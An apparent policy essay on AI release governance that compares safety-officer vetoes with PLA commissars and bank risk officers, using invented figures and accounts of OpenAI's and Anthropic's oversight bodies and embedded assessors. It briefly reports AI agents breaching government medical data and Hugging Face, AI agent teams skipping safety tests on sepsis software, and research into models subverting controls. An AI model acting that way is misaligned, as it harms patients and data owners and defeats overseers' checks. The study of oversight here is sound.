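Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to cancel GPT-6.1 but should not have been the one to decide. A developer has strong financial reasons to have the best model on the market. Even if OpenAI resists them, its rivals may take advantage of the delay, and the companies furthest behind have the most to gain from ignoring safety concerns. He also distrusts OpenAI because it had repeatedly failed to contain its own models, and when its agents got into Australian government medical data, it apparently did not tell officials for weeks. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

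His point about rivals is the hardest for a safety officer to answer. However independent she is, she can hold back only her own company's models, and each time she does, the company may lose customers to one that has no such officer. Trotsky's commissars did not have this problem, because the government placed them throughout the army. If every developer had to have an officer with similar powers, a cautious company would lose less by listening to its own.

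Governments also face pressure. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that technology billionaires had persuaded President Trump to back off an executive order on AI. The same week, more than 60 of his supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before their release. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that 87 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that pose a threat to national security. This was easy to agree with because the threat was taken as given in the question. In practice, people usually disagree about whether a model poses a threat, and officials would need much of the company's evidence to settle that.

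An outside decision-maker would therefore still depend on people inside the company. A safety officer required to report to a regulator could be useful even if the regulator held the veto.

### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

The White House has already tried to influence a release at Anthropic. The company released Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding ways to break into computer systems, only as a preview to about 50 companies. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the White House objected on security grounds when Anthropic planned to extend access to 120. Trump had made this kind of objection less likely by revoking the previous administration's order on safety testing on his first day back in office.

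Anthropic gave Mythos to a limited group, presumably so that some companies could benefit before attackers had anything similar. A veto alone could not have produced this arrangement, because it would have kept the model from everyone. Somebody had to design the compromise and decide how many customers to include. A safety officer who can also propose conditions will often be more useful to the company than one who can only refuse, and probably easier for a chief executive to accept.

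It is unclear what part the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) played in the Mythos decision or in Amodei's pause on general releases in November. The RSO has to approve relevant deployment decisions and so should have had a say in both. But when the chief executive already wants to hold a model back, the decision doesn't test whether the RSO can stop a release that the chief executive wants.

### Vetoes that leave no trace

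Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from the companies themselves, sworn testimony, or incidents too large to hide, so a count of halted models is a poor measure of a safety officer's influence. The count also misses the effect of a veto she never uses. If engineers know that she will not approve a model that fails a certain test, they may spend an extra month fixing it. She then approves it at once, and the only thing on record is her approval, even though the prospect of her veto delayed the model by a month.

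Outsiders also struggle to tell from the votes of the PLA's party committees whether a commissar influenced a decision. Members usually settle matters before they vote, so the vote could be unanimous whether the commissar privately talked the captain out of a risky manoeuvre or was ignored by everybody.

A safety officer may also approve a model she has doubts about because she expects the chief executive to override her, or because she thinks an objection would use up goodwill she needs for a more dangerous model. If she approves every model, it could therefore mean that engineers take her seriously, that she has given up, or that the models were safe.

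Drafts and dates would help tell these apart. A company could record when a team first asked to release a model, what the safety officer wanted changed, and what the team did about it. Kolter's testimony about requests for data is a small sample of this evidence, and it revealed more delays than the two formal requests alone. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose, in the annual public report that its agreements with the attorneys general require, when and how the SSC has required safeguards or delayed models. That disclosure would be much more useful if it included the requests for information and what changed as a result.

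## What a veto changes, with numbers

No AI developer has published enough of its release decisions for anyone to measure the effect of a second approval. But simple arithmetic gives an idea of what to expect, and banks have tried something similar on thousands of loans.

### One approval or two

People who judge projects reject some good ones and accept some bad ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, a 1986 paper by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, shows that the way an organisation combines their judgements affects which mistake it makes more often. In what the paper calls a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if everyone who judges it approves, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough.

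*Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) gives an example with two people who each have a 50 percent chance of approving any project. If both must approve, 25 projects out of 100 go ahead on average. If either can approve, 75 do. Adding a second person therefore makes an organisation more cautious only if she can stop a project, and makes it less cautious if she can instead start one that her colleague has rejected.

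Csaszar then tested the theory on more than 150,000 share-buying decisions by 609 mutual funds. Funds that required more managers to agree bought fewer shares, made fewer bad purchases and missed more good ones. The test was hard to pass because share prices are so unpredictable that a fund's decision rules might easily have made no difference. But the funds chose their own rules, so some of the difference may come from cautious managers choosing stricter ones.

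### A hundred releases

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer considers 100 models for release, and 20 of them are unsafe. The chief executive can't tell for certain which ones. When he decides alone, he approves 30 percent of the unsafe models and 95 percent of the safe ones, so he releases 6 unsafe models and 76 safe ones.

The company now also requires a safety officer's approval. She approves 20 percent of unsafe models and 90 percent of safe ones. Her mistakes are independent of his, so she is no more likely to approve an unsafe model that he approved than one he rejected. On average, she approves 1.2 of the 6 unsafe models he approved and 68.4 of the 76 safe ones.

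She has stopped 4.8 unsafe models and held back 7.6 safe ones. Her veto therefore does more good than harm if releasing an unsafe model harms the company and the public more than about 1.6 times as much as holding back a safe one (7.6 divided by 4.8). That condition is easily met if an unsafe model could help someone attack a power grid and delaying a safe one costs a few weeks of sales.

The rarer unsafe models are, the worse an unsafe release has to be to justify the veto. If only 5 of the 100 models are unsafe, an unsafe release has to be about 7.5 times as bad as holding back a safe one. If only one is unsafe, it has to be about 39 times as bad. Even in the original example, 7.6 of the officer's 12.4 objections are mistaken. Engineers who keep count will notice that most of her objections are wrong, and they may stop taking her seriously even though her veto is well worth having.

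Slow reviews can weaken the case for a veto as much as inaccurate ones. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) weighs the gains from more thorough evaluation against its cost. Suppose each review delays a model slightly, and the delay does a tenth as much harm as holding back a safe model. The officer reviews the 82 models that the chief executive has approved, so the delays raise the break-even figure from 1.6 to about 3.3.

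### If the product team supplies the evidence

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the product team chooses the tests, writes the summary and sends the same file to the chief executive and the safety officer. If the team never ran the test that would have exposed a danger, both will miss it.

Suppose her formal power stays the same, but she now approves 80 percent of the unsafe models that he approved, and still approves 90 percent of the safe ones. Then 4.8 unsafe models go out. Because she stops only 1.2 unsafe models and holds back as many safe ones as before, the break-even figure rises to about 6.3.

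Evidence from banking is more encouraging about a checker who relies on someone else's file. In *Playing the devil's advocate*, Berg (2014) studied 76,372 mortgage applications at a large European bank. The bank paid loan officers according to how much they lent and paid risk managers a fixed salary. Loan officers could approve ordinary applications themselves, but a risk manager had to approve the riskier ones. The risk managers never spoke to the borrowers and worked from electronic copies of the documents and from calls and emails with the loan officer.

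In May 2009 the bank began requiring this approval for more applications. Berg compared loans just above and just below the new threshold, and loans before and after the change. He found that requiring a risk manager's approval cut defaults within two years by more than half.

Among people who borrowed between 90 and 100 percent of a home's value, 9.36 percent of those with a credit rating of 5 defaulted before the change, as did 14.15 percent of those with the next worse rating, 6. After the change, loans to borrowers rated 6 needed a risk manager's approval, but loans to those rated 5 did not. The default rate for borrowers rated 6 fell to 2.54 percent, below the 4.36 percent for those rated 5.

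In slides about the study, Berg explains that the loan officer and the risk manager had the same information but different incentives. For example, one risk manager rejected a loan application for an old house because nobody had budgeted for refurbishing it. The loan officer could have spotted this too, but he was paid to lend. A safety officer who reads the same file as the chief executive may likewise notice a problem that the chief executive would prefer to overlook.

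The comparison with AI is limited because a bank can judge an application against thousands of earlier loans, and a salary is easier to verify than a claim that a model will not deceive its users. Some loan officers also changed the figures they entered to avoid review. When Berg corrected for this, the estimated benefit shrank slightly and became less certain. A product team could similarly avoid review by describing a new model as a minor update.

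### When someone can override her

In the case with the independent safety officer, she objected to 4.8 unsafe models and missed 1.2. If the chief executive overrides half of those objections, another 2.4 unsafe models go out, for a total of 3.6. If he also accepts all her objections to safe models, the break-even figure rises to about 3.2. He would have to be unlucky or badly motivated to override only correct objections, but that could happen if the most capable models are both the most profitable and the most dangerous.

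A board with no stake in the launch might judge her objections better. Suppose it overrides three quarters of her mistaken objections and a quarter of her correct ones. The company then releases 2.4 unsafe models and 74.1 safe ones.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Unsafe models released | Safe models released | Break-even: cost of an unsafe release relative to holding back a safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
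| Chief executive alone | 6 | 76 | No veto |
| Joint approval, independent officer | 1.2 | 68.4 | 1.6 |
| Joint approval, officer relies on the product team | 4.8 | 68.4 | 6.3 |
| Independent officer, chief executive overrides half her correct objections | 3.6 | 68.4 | 3.2 |
| Independent officer, board overrides mostly her mistaken objections | 2.4 | 74.1 | 0.5 |

The arrangement as a whole is worthwhile even if an unsafe release is only about half as bad as holding back a safe model, which makes the board's override look attractive. But compared with letting the officer's objections stand, the board releases 5.7 more safe models and 1.2 more unsafe ones. The override is therefore worthwhile only if an unsafe release is less than about 4.8 times as bad as holding back a safe model. For a model that might cause a catastrophe, the company would be better off without the override, even though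 the board's judgement is good.

### Bargaining before the vote

Now suppose that the engineers, expecting the officer to object, repair half of the unsafe models before submitting them. The chief executive and the officer then consider 10 unsafe models and 90 safe ones. At the same approval rates as before, the company releases 0.6 unsafe models and about 77 safe ones. That is slightly more safe models than the chief executive would have released alone, although the company has to pay for the repairs. Prompting such repairs could easily be the most valuable effect of a veto.

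Berg compares risk managers to the devil's advocate, the Catholic official who used to argue against making someone a saint. He says the Church seldom rejected candidates, because the official's presence was enough to discipline the people who proposed them. The bank's risk managers approved about 80 percent of the applications they reviewed, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The two sides can also bargain over the terms of a release. Suppose the options run from 0 (no release) to 100 (releasing the model to everyone). The chief executive wants 100. The safety officer wants 30, and dislikes a release that is too wide as much as one that is too narrow by the same amount. She would rather have anything below 60 than no release, because 60 is as far from 30 as 0 is. If the chief executive knows this, he will propose 59 and she will accept.

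Her veto has cut the release from 100 to 59, but she considers that nearly as bad as no release. The chief executive gets almost all the benefit of the compromise because he makes the proposals and she can only accept or refuse them. She would do better if she could propose conditions herself, or if he believed she would turn down 59 and wait for a better offer.

Some of the changes people make to get a proposal approved only make it look better. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) examined 10,568 credit ratings that loan officers at six Swiss banks proposed for small businesses. About 78 percent of the ratings needed a credit officer's approval. Loan officers proposed higher ratings when they needed approval, and the credit officers, who expected this, lowered many of them. More experienced loan officers inflated the parts of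 a rating that a credit officer was least likely to correct. Overall, requiring approval did not make the rating process more informative.

Only one of the six banks had a large share of both kinds of rating, so other differences between the banks may explain some of this. The study is still a useful warning. Brown and colleagues point out that loan officers have more discretion over small-business loans than over the mortgages Berg studied, and a release decision is probably closer to a small-business loan. A product team can report a test score accurately while exaggerating how hard it tried to make the model misbehave. A safety officer would need to run some tests herself, or at least see the raw results, to catch that.

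### Formal and real authority

A veto is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what she is approving. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. It models a boss who can always reverse her subordinate's proposal. The subordinate looks for a project he likes, and the boss chooses how much effort to spend investigating the options herself. If she learns enough, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she approves his proposal, because she might replace it with something worse.

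In the model, the boss is informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. She decides for herself with probability *E*, and approves his choice without understanding it with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9, she holds all the formal authority but has real authority only 20 percent of the time. He has it 72 percent of the time. In the remaining 8 percent, neither knows enough to choose a project, so nothing happens.

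Aghion and Tirole show that a boss loses real authority when she supervises too many people or has to decide quickly. In their model, she investigates a product only briefly if it will soon be obsolete, and not at all if she trusts her subordinate enough. An AI model is such a product if rivals may overtake it within months.

Suppose the independent officer in the worked example is overloaded. She has time to study only a quarter of the models that reach her and approves the rest without studying them. Then 4.8 unsafe models go out, as many as when she relied on the product team's evidence.

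A safety officer does not have to sign what she does not understand. Aghion and Tirole add in a footnote that if one of the possible projects would do harm, an uninformed boss can use her formal authority to obtain information, by withholding approval until her subordinate shows her verifiable evidence that the proposed project is not the harmful one. The Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI seems to have done this when it asked for data before its final reviews. This works best under joint approval, where the model is held until she signs.

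But a veto can also make people less open. In Aghion and Tirole's model, if the two sides want different enough things, the subordinate withholds what he knows because a better-informed boss is more likely to overrule him. An engineer might mention a vague doubt to an adviser over lunch but keep it from someone who could cancel his launch.

Someone can also have real authority without formal authority. A PLA commissar who needs a majority to block a plan may still influence it heavily, because his own staff tell him what is happening in the unit.

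### Would a persuasive adviser do better?

If the safety officer holds a veto, the chief executive has a reason to appoint someone agreeable. Without the veto, he might appoint someone who understands the models better or is more willing to annoy him. A fair comparison of the two arrangements has to account for this difference in who gets appointed.

Suppose the adviser without a veto objects to 80 percent of the unsafe models that the chief executive wants to release, and persuades him half the time. She stops 2.4 of the 6, so 3.6 go out. The milder officer with a veto objects to only 30 percent, so she stops 1.8 and 4.2 go out. To match the adviser, the officer would have to object to 40 percent, which is the adviser's 80 percent multiplied by her 50 percent chance of persuading him.

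This is a serious objection, but it assumes that the adviser is equally persuasive about every model. She will probably find it easy to delay a minor model and very hard to delay the one that investors are waiting for. If that model is also the most dangerous, her average success rate will make her look more effective than she is.

A veto can also make its holder work harder. Aghion and Tirole find that people have more reason to inform themselves when nobody can overrule them, since what they learn is more likely to affect the decision. An adviser whom the chief executive keeps ignoring may eventually read the test results less carefully.

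Their argument has an exception. Giving someone authority may make him less diligent if he has an option that suits him and requires no investigation. A safety officer always has such an option, because she can refuse every model and never be blamed for an accident. A company could guard against this by requiring her to explain each refusal in writing and say what evidence would change her mind.

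Berg's results also suggest that a veto holder need not be exceptional. The risk managers in his study knew no more than the loan officers, and their involvement cut defaults by about as much for experienced loan officers as for inexperienced ones. The selection objection is therefore a good argument against letting the chief executive choose the veto holder alone, but a weaker one against the veto itself.

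### Who answers for the decision

The chief executive may also become less careful once he knows that someone else will check the model. Suppose the officer relies on the product team's evidence and lets through 80 percent of the unsafe models he approves. If he becomes only slightly less careful, and approves 37.5 percent of the 20 unsafe models instead of 30 percent, 7.5 reach her and 6 are released, as many as he would have released alone. The company is also still holding back safe models. An independent officer gives much better protection, because she would let only 4 unsafe models through even if the chief executive approved every model.

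Adding more approvers may not solve this. In Aghion and Tirole's model, several owners who share the profits equally each have less reason to investigate than a sole owner would, although several brief investigations can sometimes reveal more than a single thorough one. Anthropic's rule that four people or bodies must approve certain risk reports could have the same problem if each assumes another has read the appendix.

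Berg's bank made responsibility fairly clear. When too many loans defaulted, it blamed risk management, not the loan officers. That gave the risk managers a strong reason to be careful, but the loan officers, who knew the borrowers best, had little to lose from a bad loan.

A recent experiment offers some evidence on whether naming a responsible person helps. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose between safety and money. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a project manager divided it among eight programmers, all running on the same AI model.

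The teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built it than when a single agent did. With two less capable models, the gaps were 1 and 5 points. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. They explained much less in another task, building a system to recommend news articles.

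Making one programmer the safety lead raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points compared with an ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points. Telling every programmer they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap. Requiring a reviewer to approve each piece of work did not either, even when the reviewer had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

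Srinivasan and colleagues tested only AI agents, all of them Anthropic's Claude models. Human employees have careers and reputations to protect, so they may behave differently. The safety lead could also change any file in the project to fix a problem, which is more power than a veto. Still, the reviews' poor results are a reason to doubt that a required signature is enough. The agents did better when one of them had to examine the finished system and could repair it.

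An AI developer could apply this even if two people must approve each release. The chief executive could answer for the decision to release the model, and the safety officer for making sure someone has tested the complete system for the dangers in question. If the model later caused harm that nobody had tested for, an investigator would at least know whom to ask about the missing test.

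## Who appoints, ranks and removes the second officer

Making someone responsible for the tests helps only if that person can report a bad result without endangering their job. A safety officer who objects to a release still has to work for the company afterward, often under a chief executive who chose her and can dismiss her.

### One step below the commander

A junior checker is close to the work and costs little, but a commander can easily ignore him, and he often hears of a decision only after his seniors have made it. Lim's answer is a political officer one rank below the commander, who would get a hearing while the commander kept the final say. That avoids deadlock, but it lets the commander overrule the officer on the decisions that worry the officer most.

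The Soviet political deputy held roughly this position after 1942. His commander had a reason to listen to him beyond the deputy's rank, because the deputy sent reports to the party.

An AI developer that copied Lim's proposal would make its safety officer an executive who reports directly to the chief executive. She would then attend launch planning meetings months before anyone asked for her approval. But the same rank would protect her less than it protects an army officer. A chief executive usually hires and dismisses the executives who report to him, whereas a commander does not normally hire or dismiss his own deputy, because a higher headquarters assigns them both.

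Equal rank is harder to create in a company. The PLA can give a commissar the same grade as his commander because its scale of grades covers every officer, while a chief executive has no equals on the staff. A co-founder comes closest. A board member outranks the chief executive and can oppose him without fearing for her job, but she is rarely on site. If she starts making his decisions, she also becomes responsible for the results, as the Soviet commissars of 1941 did.

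### Risk officers at banks

Banks offer some evidence on whether standing matters, because many already had a chief risk officer when the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 showed which had taken too much risk. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli scored about 70 of the largest listed American banking groups on the strength of their risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people, and was paid a lot relative to the chief executive. The score also covered the experience of the board's risk committee and how often it met.

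Banks with high scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses, and better returns during it. Ellul and Yerramilli found that, from 1995 to 2010, banks with a high score in one year had a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that American banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had smaller losses on their shares during the crisis, and a better return on equity, than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. Common measures of good governance, such as the share of independent directors, mostly had no such link with performance, and some were associated with worse results. An independent board may therefore be of little use if the person who understands the risks has to speak to it through the chief executive.

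Neither study can establish that a powerful risk officer made a bank safer. A cautious bank may both pay its risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans, so the officer's salary may only reflect that caution. Ellul and Yerramilli used the previous year's score, but this does not remove the problem, because a bank's culture lasts longer than a year. The bias could also run the other way if banks strengthened the post because they had already taken large risks. Berg's mortgage study is better evidence of cause because the bank he examined changed its rule on a known date, but the study concerned the power to approve loans, not the approver's rank.

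Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's 2015 governance principles, a bank's board or its risk committee should approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer. If the officer leaves, the bank should disclose it publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. An AI developer could adopt the same rule for its safety officer now. A chief executive could still remove an awkward safety officer, but he would have to explain the decision to people who do not work for him.

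### A separate chain inside the same army

A commissar rises through a chain of political officers that runs alongside the military one and ends at the Political Work Department of the Central Military Commission, so his career does not depend on his commander alone. On paper, this gives him protection that a safety officer under a chief executive lacks.

Li argues that the political chain is much less independent than it looks. Political officers report only to superiors inside the PLA, which also selects and trains them, and the party's civilian bodies have no authority over them. Li applies the political economist Anthony Downs's 1967 argument that a supervisory agency has to be external to the organisation it supervises. By that standard the political chain is not a reliable outside control, since the supervisors and the supervised compete for promotion in the same army.

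His evidence is Xi's campaign against corruption, in which investigators caught as many political officers as military, logistics or armament officers. This is suggestive, but figures for how many officers of each kind the PLA has would make the comparison more meaningful. Political officers also have more opportunity to take bribes, because they help decide promotions. Still, they do not seem to have been noticeably more honest than other officers, even though their job was to keep the army loyal and honest.

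Xi apparently had similar doubts about the political chain and decided that investigators should not answer to officers they might have to investigate. In the reforms that began in 2015, Li explains, he took the discipline inspectors, military prosecutors and courts out of the political work system and had them report directly to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, a post he holds himself.

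### The fall of Miao Hua

Admiral Miao Hua, a career political officer who headed the whole political chain, was soon among those under investigation. He had run the Political Work Department since 2017, which gave him a large say in which officers were promoted. China's defence ministry announced his suspension in November 2024, and the legislature removed him from the Central Military Commission in June 2025. In October 2025 the party expelled him and eight other senior officers, accusing them of serious crimes involving very large sums of money. The other eight included his executive deputy and the political commissars of the army and the navy.

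Xu Caihou, an earlier head of the army's political work, fell in 2014, and the military press spent years denouncing his influence and that of his colleague Guo Boxiong. Mulvenon (2022), in *CCP Decision-Making and the 20th Party Congress*, describes a November 2017 article that credited Xi with saving the armed forces from the two men. By then Miao was in charge of political work and sat on the newly appointed commission. The party has since expelled two of the six officers Mulvenon lists as members, Miao and Wei Fenghe, and put a third, Zhang Youxia, under investigation.

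In January 2026 the party announced investigations into Zhang, the commission's senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, who headed its Joint Staff Department. Snape points out in *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* that the army's newspaper accused them of trampling on the Chairman Responsibility System, the rules that give Xi the final decision on all major military questions. Under those rules, the chairman must approve the appointment and removal of senior officers. Even a vice chairman needs his signature to leave Beijing on a troop inspection.

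Outsiders cannot tell how far these purges removed corrupt officers and how far they removed people Xi no longer trusted. Snape does not guess why Zhang and Liu fell, but she observes that the party does not remove powerful people mainly by applying clear rules impartially. It also judges past conduct by later standards, so conduct that was normal at the time can later count against an officer.

Either explanation is a reason not to copy the arrangement. If Miao was corrupt, the political chain failed for years to detect corruption in its own chief. If he was out of favour, every commissar below him has learned that good standing depends on Xi's opinion. The January investigations left Zhang Shengmin, the head of military discipline, as the only officer serving on the commission with Xi. The remaining check on the army comes from Xi as chairman, and nobody in the army is in a position to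 check him.

### A founder as safety officer

Anthropic chose a co-founder, Jared Kaplan, as its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The choice has advantages, because Kaplan understands the models, has known Amodei for years, and would be awkward to dismiss. Engineers are unlikely to leave him out of a meeting. He has about as much standing, in Ellul and Yerramilli's terms, as a risk officer could have.

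But the founder serving as second officer also owns part of the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) expects the outsiders who assess the company to hold no equity in the developer they evaluate, a condition no founder could meet. An inside officer does a different job, though, and a shareholder has every reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin the company. His stake is more of a problem with ordinary risks, where a launch is certain to raise revenue and only might do harm. He may also find it hard to believe that the company he built to be careful is being careless.

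Anthropic's policy does not settle whom the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) answers to. This may hardly matter when the RSO is a founder, but it would matter a great deal if the next one were an ordinary employee, who would have the same formal power without most of the protection that comes with being a founder. Anthropic could guard against that by requiring the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent to appoint or remove an RSO.

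### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reports to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the kind of reporting line Aebi and his colleagues found at the better-performing banks. But the foundation's board and the company's board have almost the same members, and Bret Taylor chairs both. When Not For Private Gain reviewed the arrangement in September 2026, the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board.

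A director who sits on both boards might approve a launch plan as a director of the company and then have to consider halting it as a member of the SSC. She is legally expected to keep the two roles apart, and OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require annual training on how to do so. The overlap has some merit, since a director who hears the company's plans early may spot a problem that an outsider would miss, but she will also have helped set the revenue target that the launch is supposed to meet.

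David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two directors OpenAI had added since the restructuring, joined both boards. Not For Private Gain adds that both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Customers have some interest in a safe product, but they also want the next model soon.

Lack of staff is a further weakness, particularly for a committee of part-time directors. The foundation had made several hires for its grant-making but, as far as the public could see, none to oversee the company. It also had no chief executive. The agreements oblige the company to give the foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, so the company pays for its own oversight. A committee without staff has to rely on evidence from the people it oversees, which removes much of the value of a veto. By contrast, a PLA commissar at regiment level or above has his own department.

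### Paul Christiano joins the committee

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he appears to be the second foundation-only director that the agreements required within a year of the restructuring.

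The observer's seat is a clever solution to the problem of overlap. Christiano can hear what the company plans without having voted for it.

Christiano also does not appear to be an agreeable appointee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he gave what he called subjective estimates of the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI: 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked people to judge every developer by behaviour they can verify from outside.

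A person with this reputation has influence beyond his formal powers. If he resigned in protest, the whole field would want to know why, and OpenAI's leaders presumably understand that. But he can do so only once, and until then his presence makes the company look more careful whether or not he changes anything. He is also one member of a committee, with another job. He remains an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models from OpenAI and its rivals. He will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and anything else involving OpenAI, so the center loses some of his help as OpenAI gains a capable overseer.

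### Three dismissals

The people who supply a committee with evidence also need protection, and most have far less than Christiano. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Jasmine Wang had co-led the work on safety cases, and Mikita Balesni had worked on alignment tests and on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable.

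In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered several circulating accusations in a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and a third advisory body. They denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, a story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that Korbak had followed existing policies while the company was still working out the rules for an unprecedented investigation, and that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed.

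The accusation against Wang concerned an executive's email. By her account, she had access to the mailbox for recruiting, and the IT department had failed to remove that access when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

The company's side is harder to reconstruct, because the letter addresses both rumours and reasons for dismissal without making clear which accusations OpenAI acted on. The accusations would be serious if true. A company investigating how its own models broke into another firm holds information that could help attackers, and it cannot let each researcher decide what to share. Few employers would overlook an employee reading an executive's private messages. Safety researchers should not be immune from dismissal just because their work is important, since a safety officer could misuse that immunity as easily as anyone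 else.

The researchers' strongest argument, which holds whoever is right about the facts, is that their former colleagues can only guess what is allowed if conduct that was normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next. People who are unsure what they may say to an outside evaluator will probably say less. The PLA's habit of judging officers by later standards has the same effect on a much larger scale, although OpenAI's researchers lost only their jobs, not their liberty.

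They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside evaluators much narrower access. OpenAI did not end that work, and in November it announced agreements with METR and three other assessors. The fear about narrower access was more accurate.

Anthropic faced a milder test in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that several current employees publicly supported him, including Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work there. Their support is a good sign that staff can speak, though doing so is easier for a well-known safety lead than for a junior engineer, and neither company had to hold back a model as a result.

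A rule on removal would have helped both sides at OpenAI, where the three researchers wrote to the SSC only after they had lost their jobs. The rule could have required the company to give the committee its reasons before dismissing anyone who prepares evidence on catastrophic risk or deals with outside evaluators. If the reasons were good, the committee could have confirmed them, and colleagues would have had less to fear. Otherwise, someone outside management would have found out before the researchers were gone.

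### Anthropic's pledge to admit outsiders

Li objects to commissars because they belong to the organisation they watch. Embedded assessors are meant to avoid this problem because another organisation employs them. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving a team of them continuing access similar to an employee's. The assessors would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. According to Nolan, they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish without the company's editorial control.

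Amodei cites bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees as a precedent. The comparison slightly overstates the assessors' independence and power, because an AI developer invites them. A bank supervisor is a public official whom the bank did not choose and cannot remove, and whose agency can punish the bank.

METR's team began work under these terms in October. Anthropic is also using SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it would be a less obvious choice than METR for an adversarial assessor. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation, what assessors should see, or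 how they should report it.

In November, METR published a report that was probably unwelcome to Anthropic, on the company's use of AI to speed up the development of its models. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful models by itself. But Anthropic says it cannot publish all its safety information, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Readers may therefore sometimes get an assessor's conclusion without all the evidence behind it.

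### OpenAI's assessors and their terms

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access on the same day as Amodei. Later that month OpenAI published the principles it wanted assessors to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they included time for a developer to fix problems before anyone publishes them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw, but if the finding is that a model deceives its users, customers may learn of it after they have started using the model.

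The four agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower than Altman's promise. The clearest account of the terms, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, to examine the company's own tests for deception and similar faults. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab and one of the assessors, takes no payment. Its staff work at OpenAI's offices and can read models' raw reasoning, selected tests and a large number of past transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each member of the team. Transluce warns that this access is not comparable to employee-level access.

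Transluce decides what its report concludes. OpenAI sees the report first and can request the removal of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The published report therefore omits the models that outsiders know least about, including any that resemble the ones that broke into Hugging Face. Transluce can still disclose what access it requested but did not get, and whether the redactions affected its conclusions.

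Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has a larger role. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether training encourages models to subvert their controls, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it occurs during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

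*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that her team skipped a test, Apollo has to find a record of the omission or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined.

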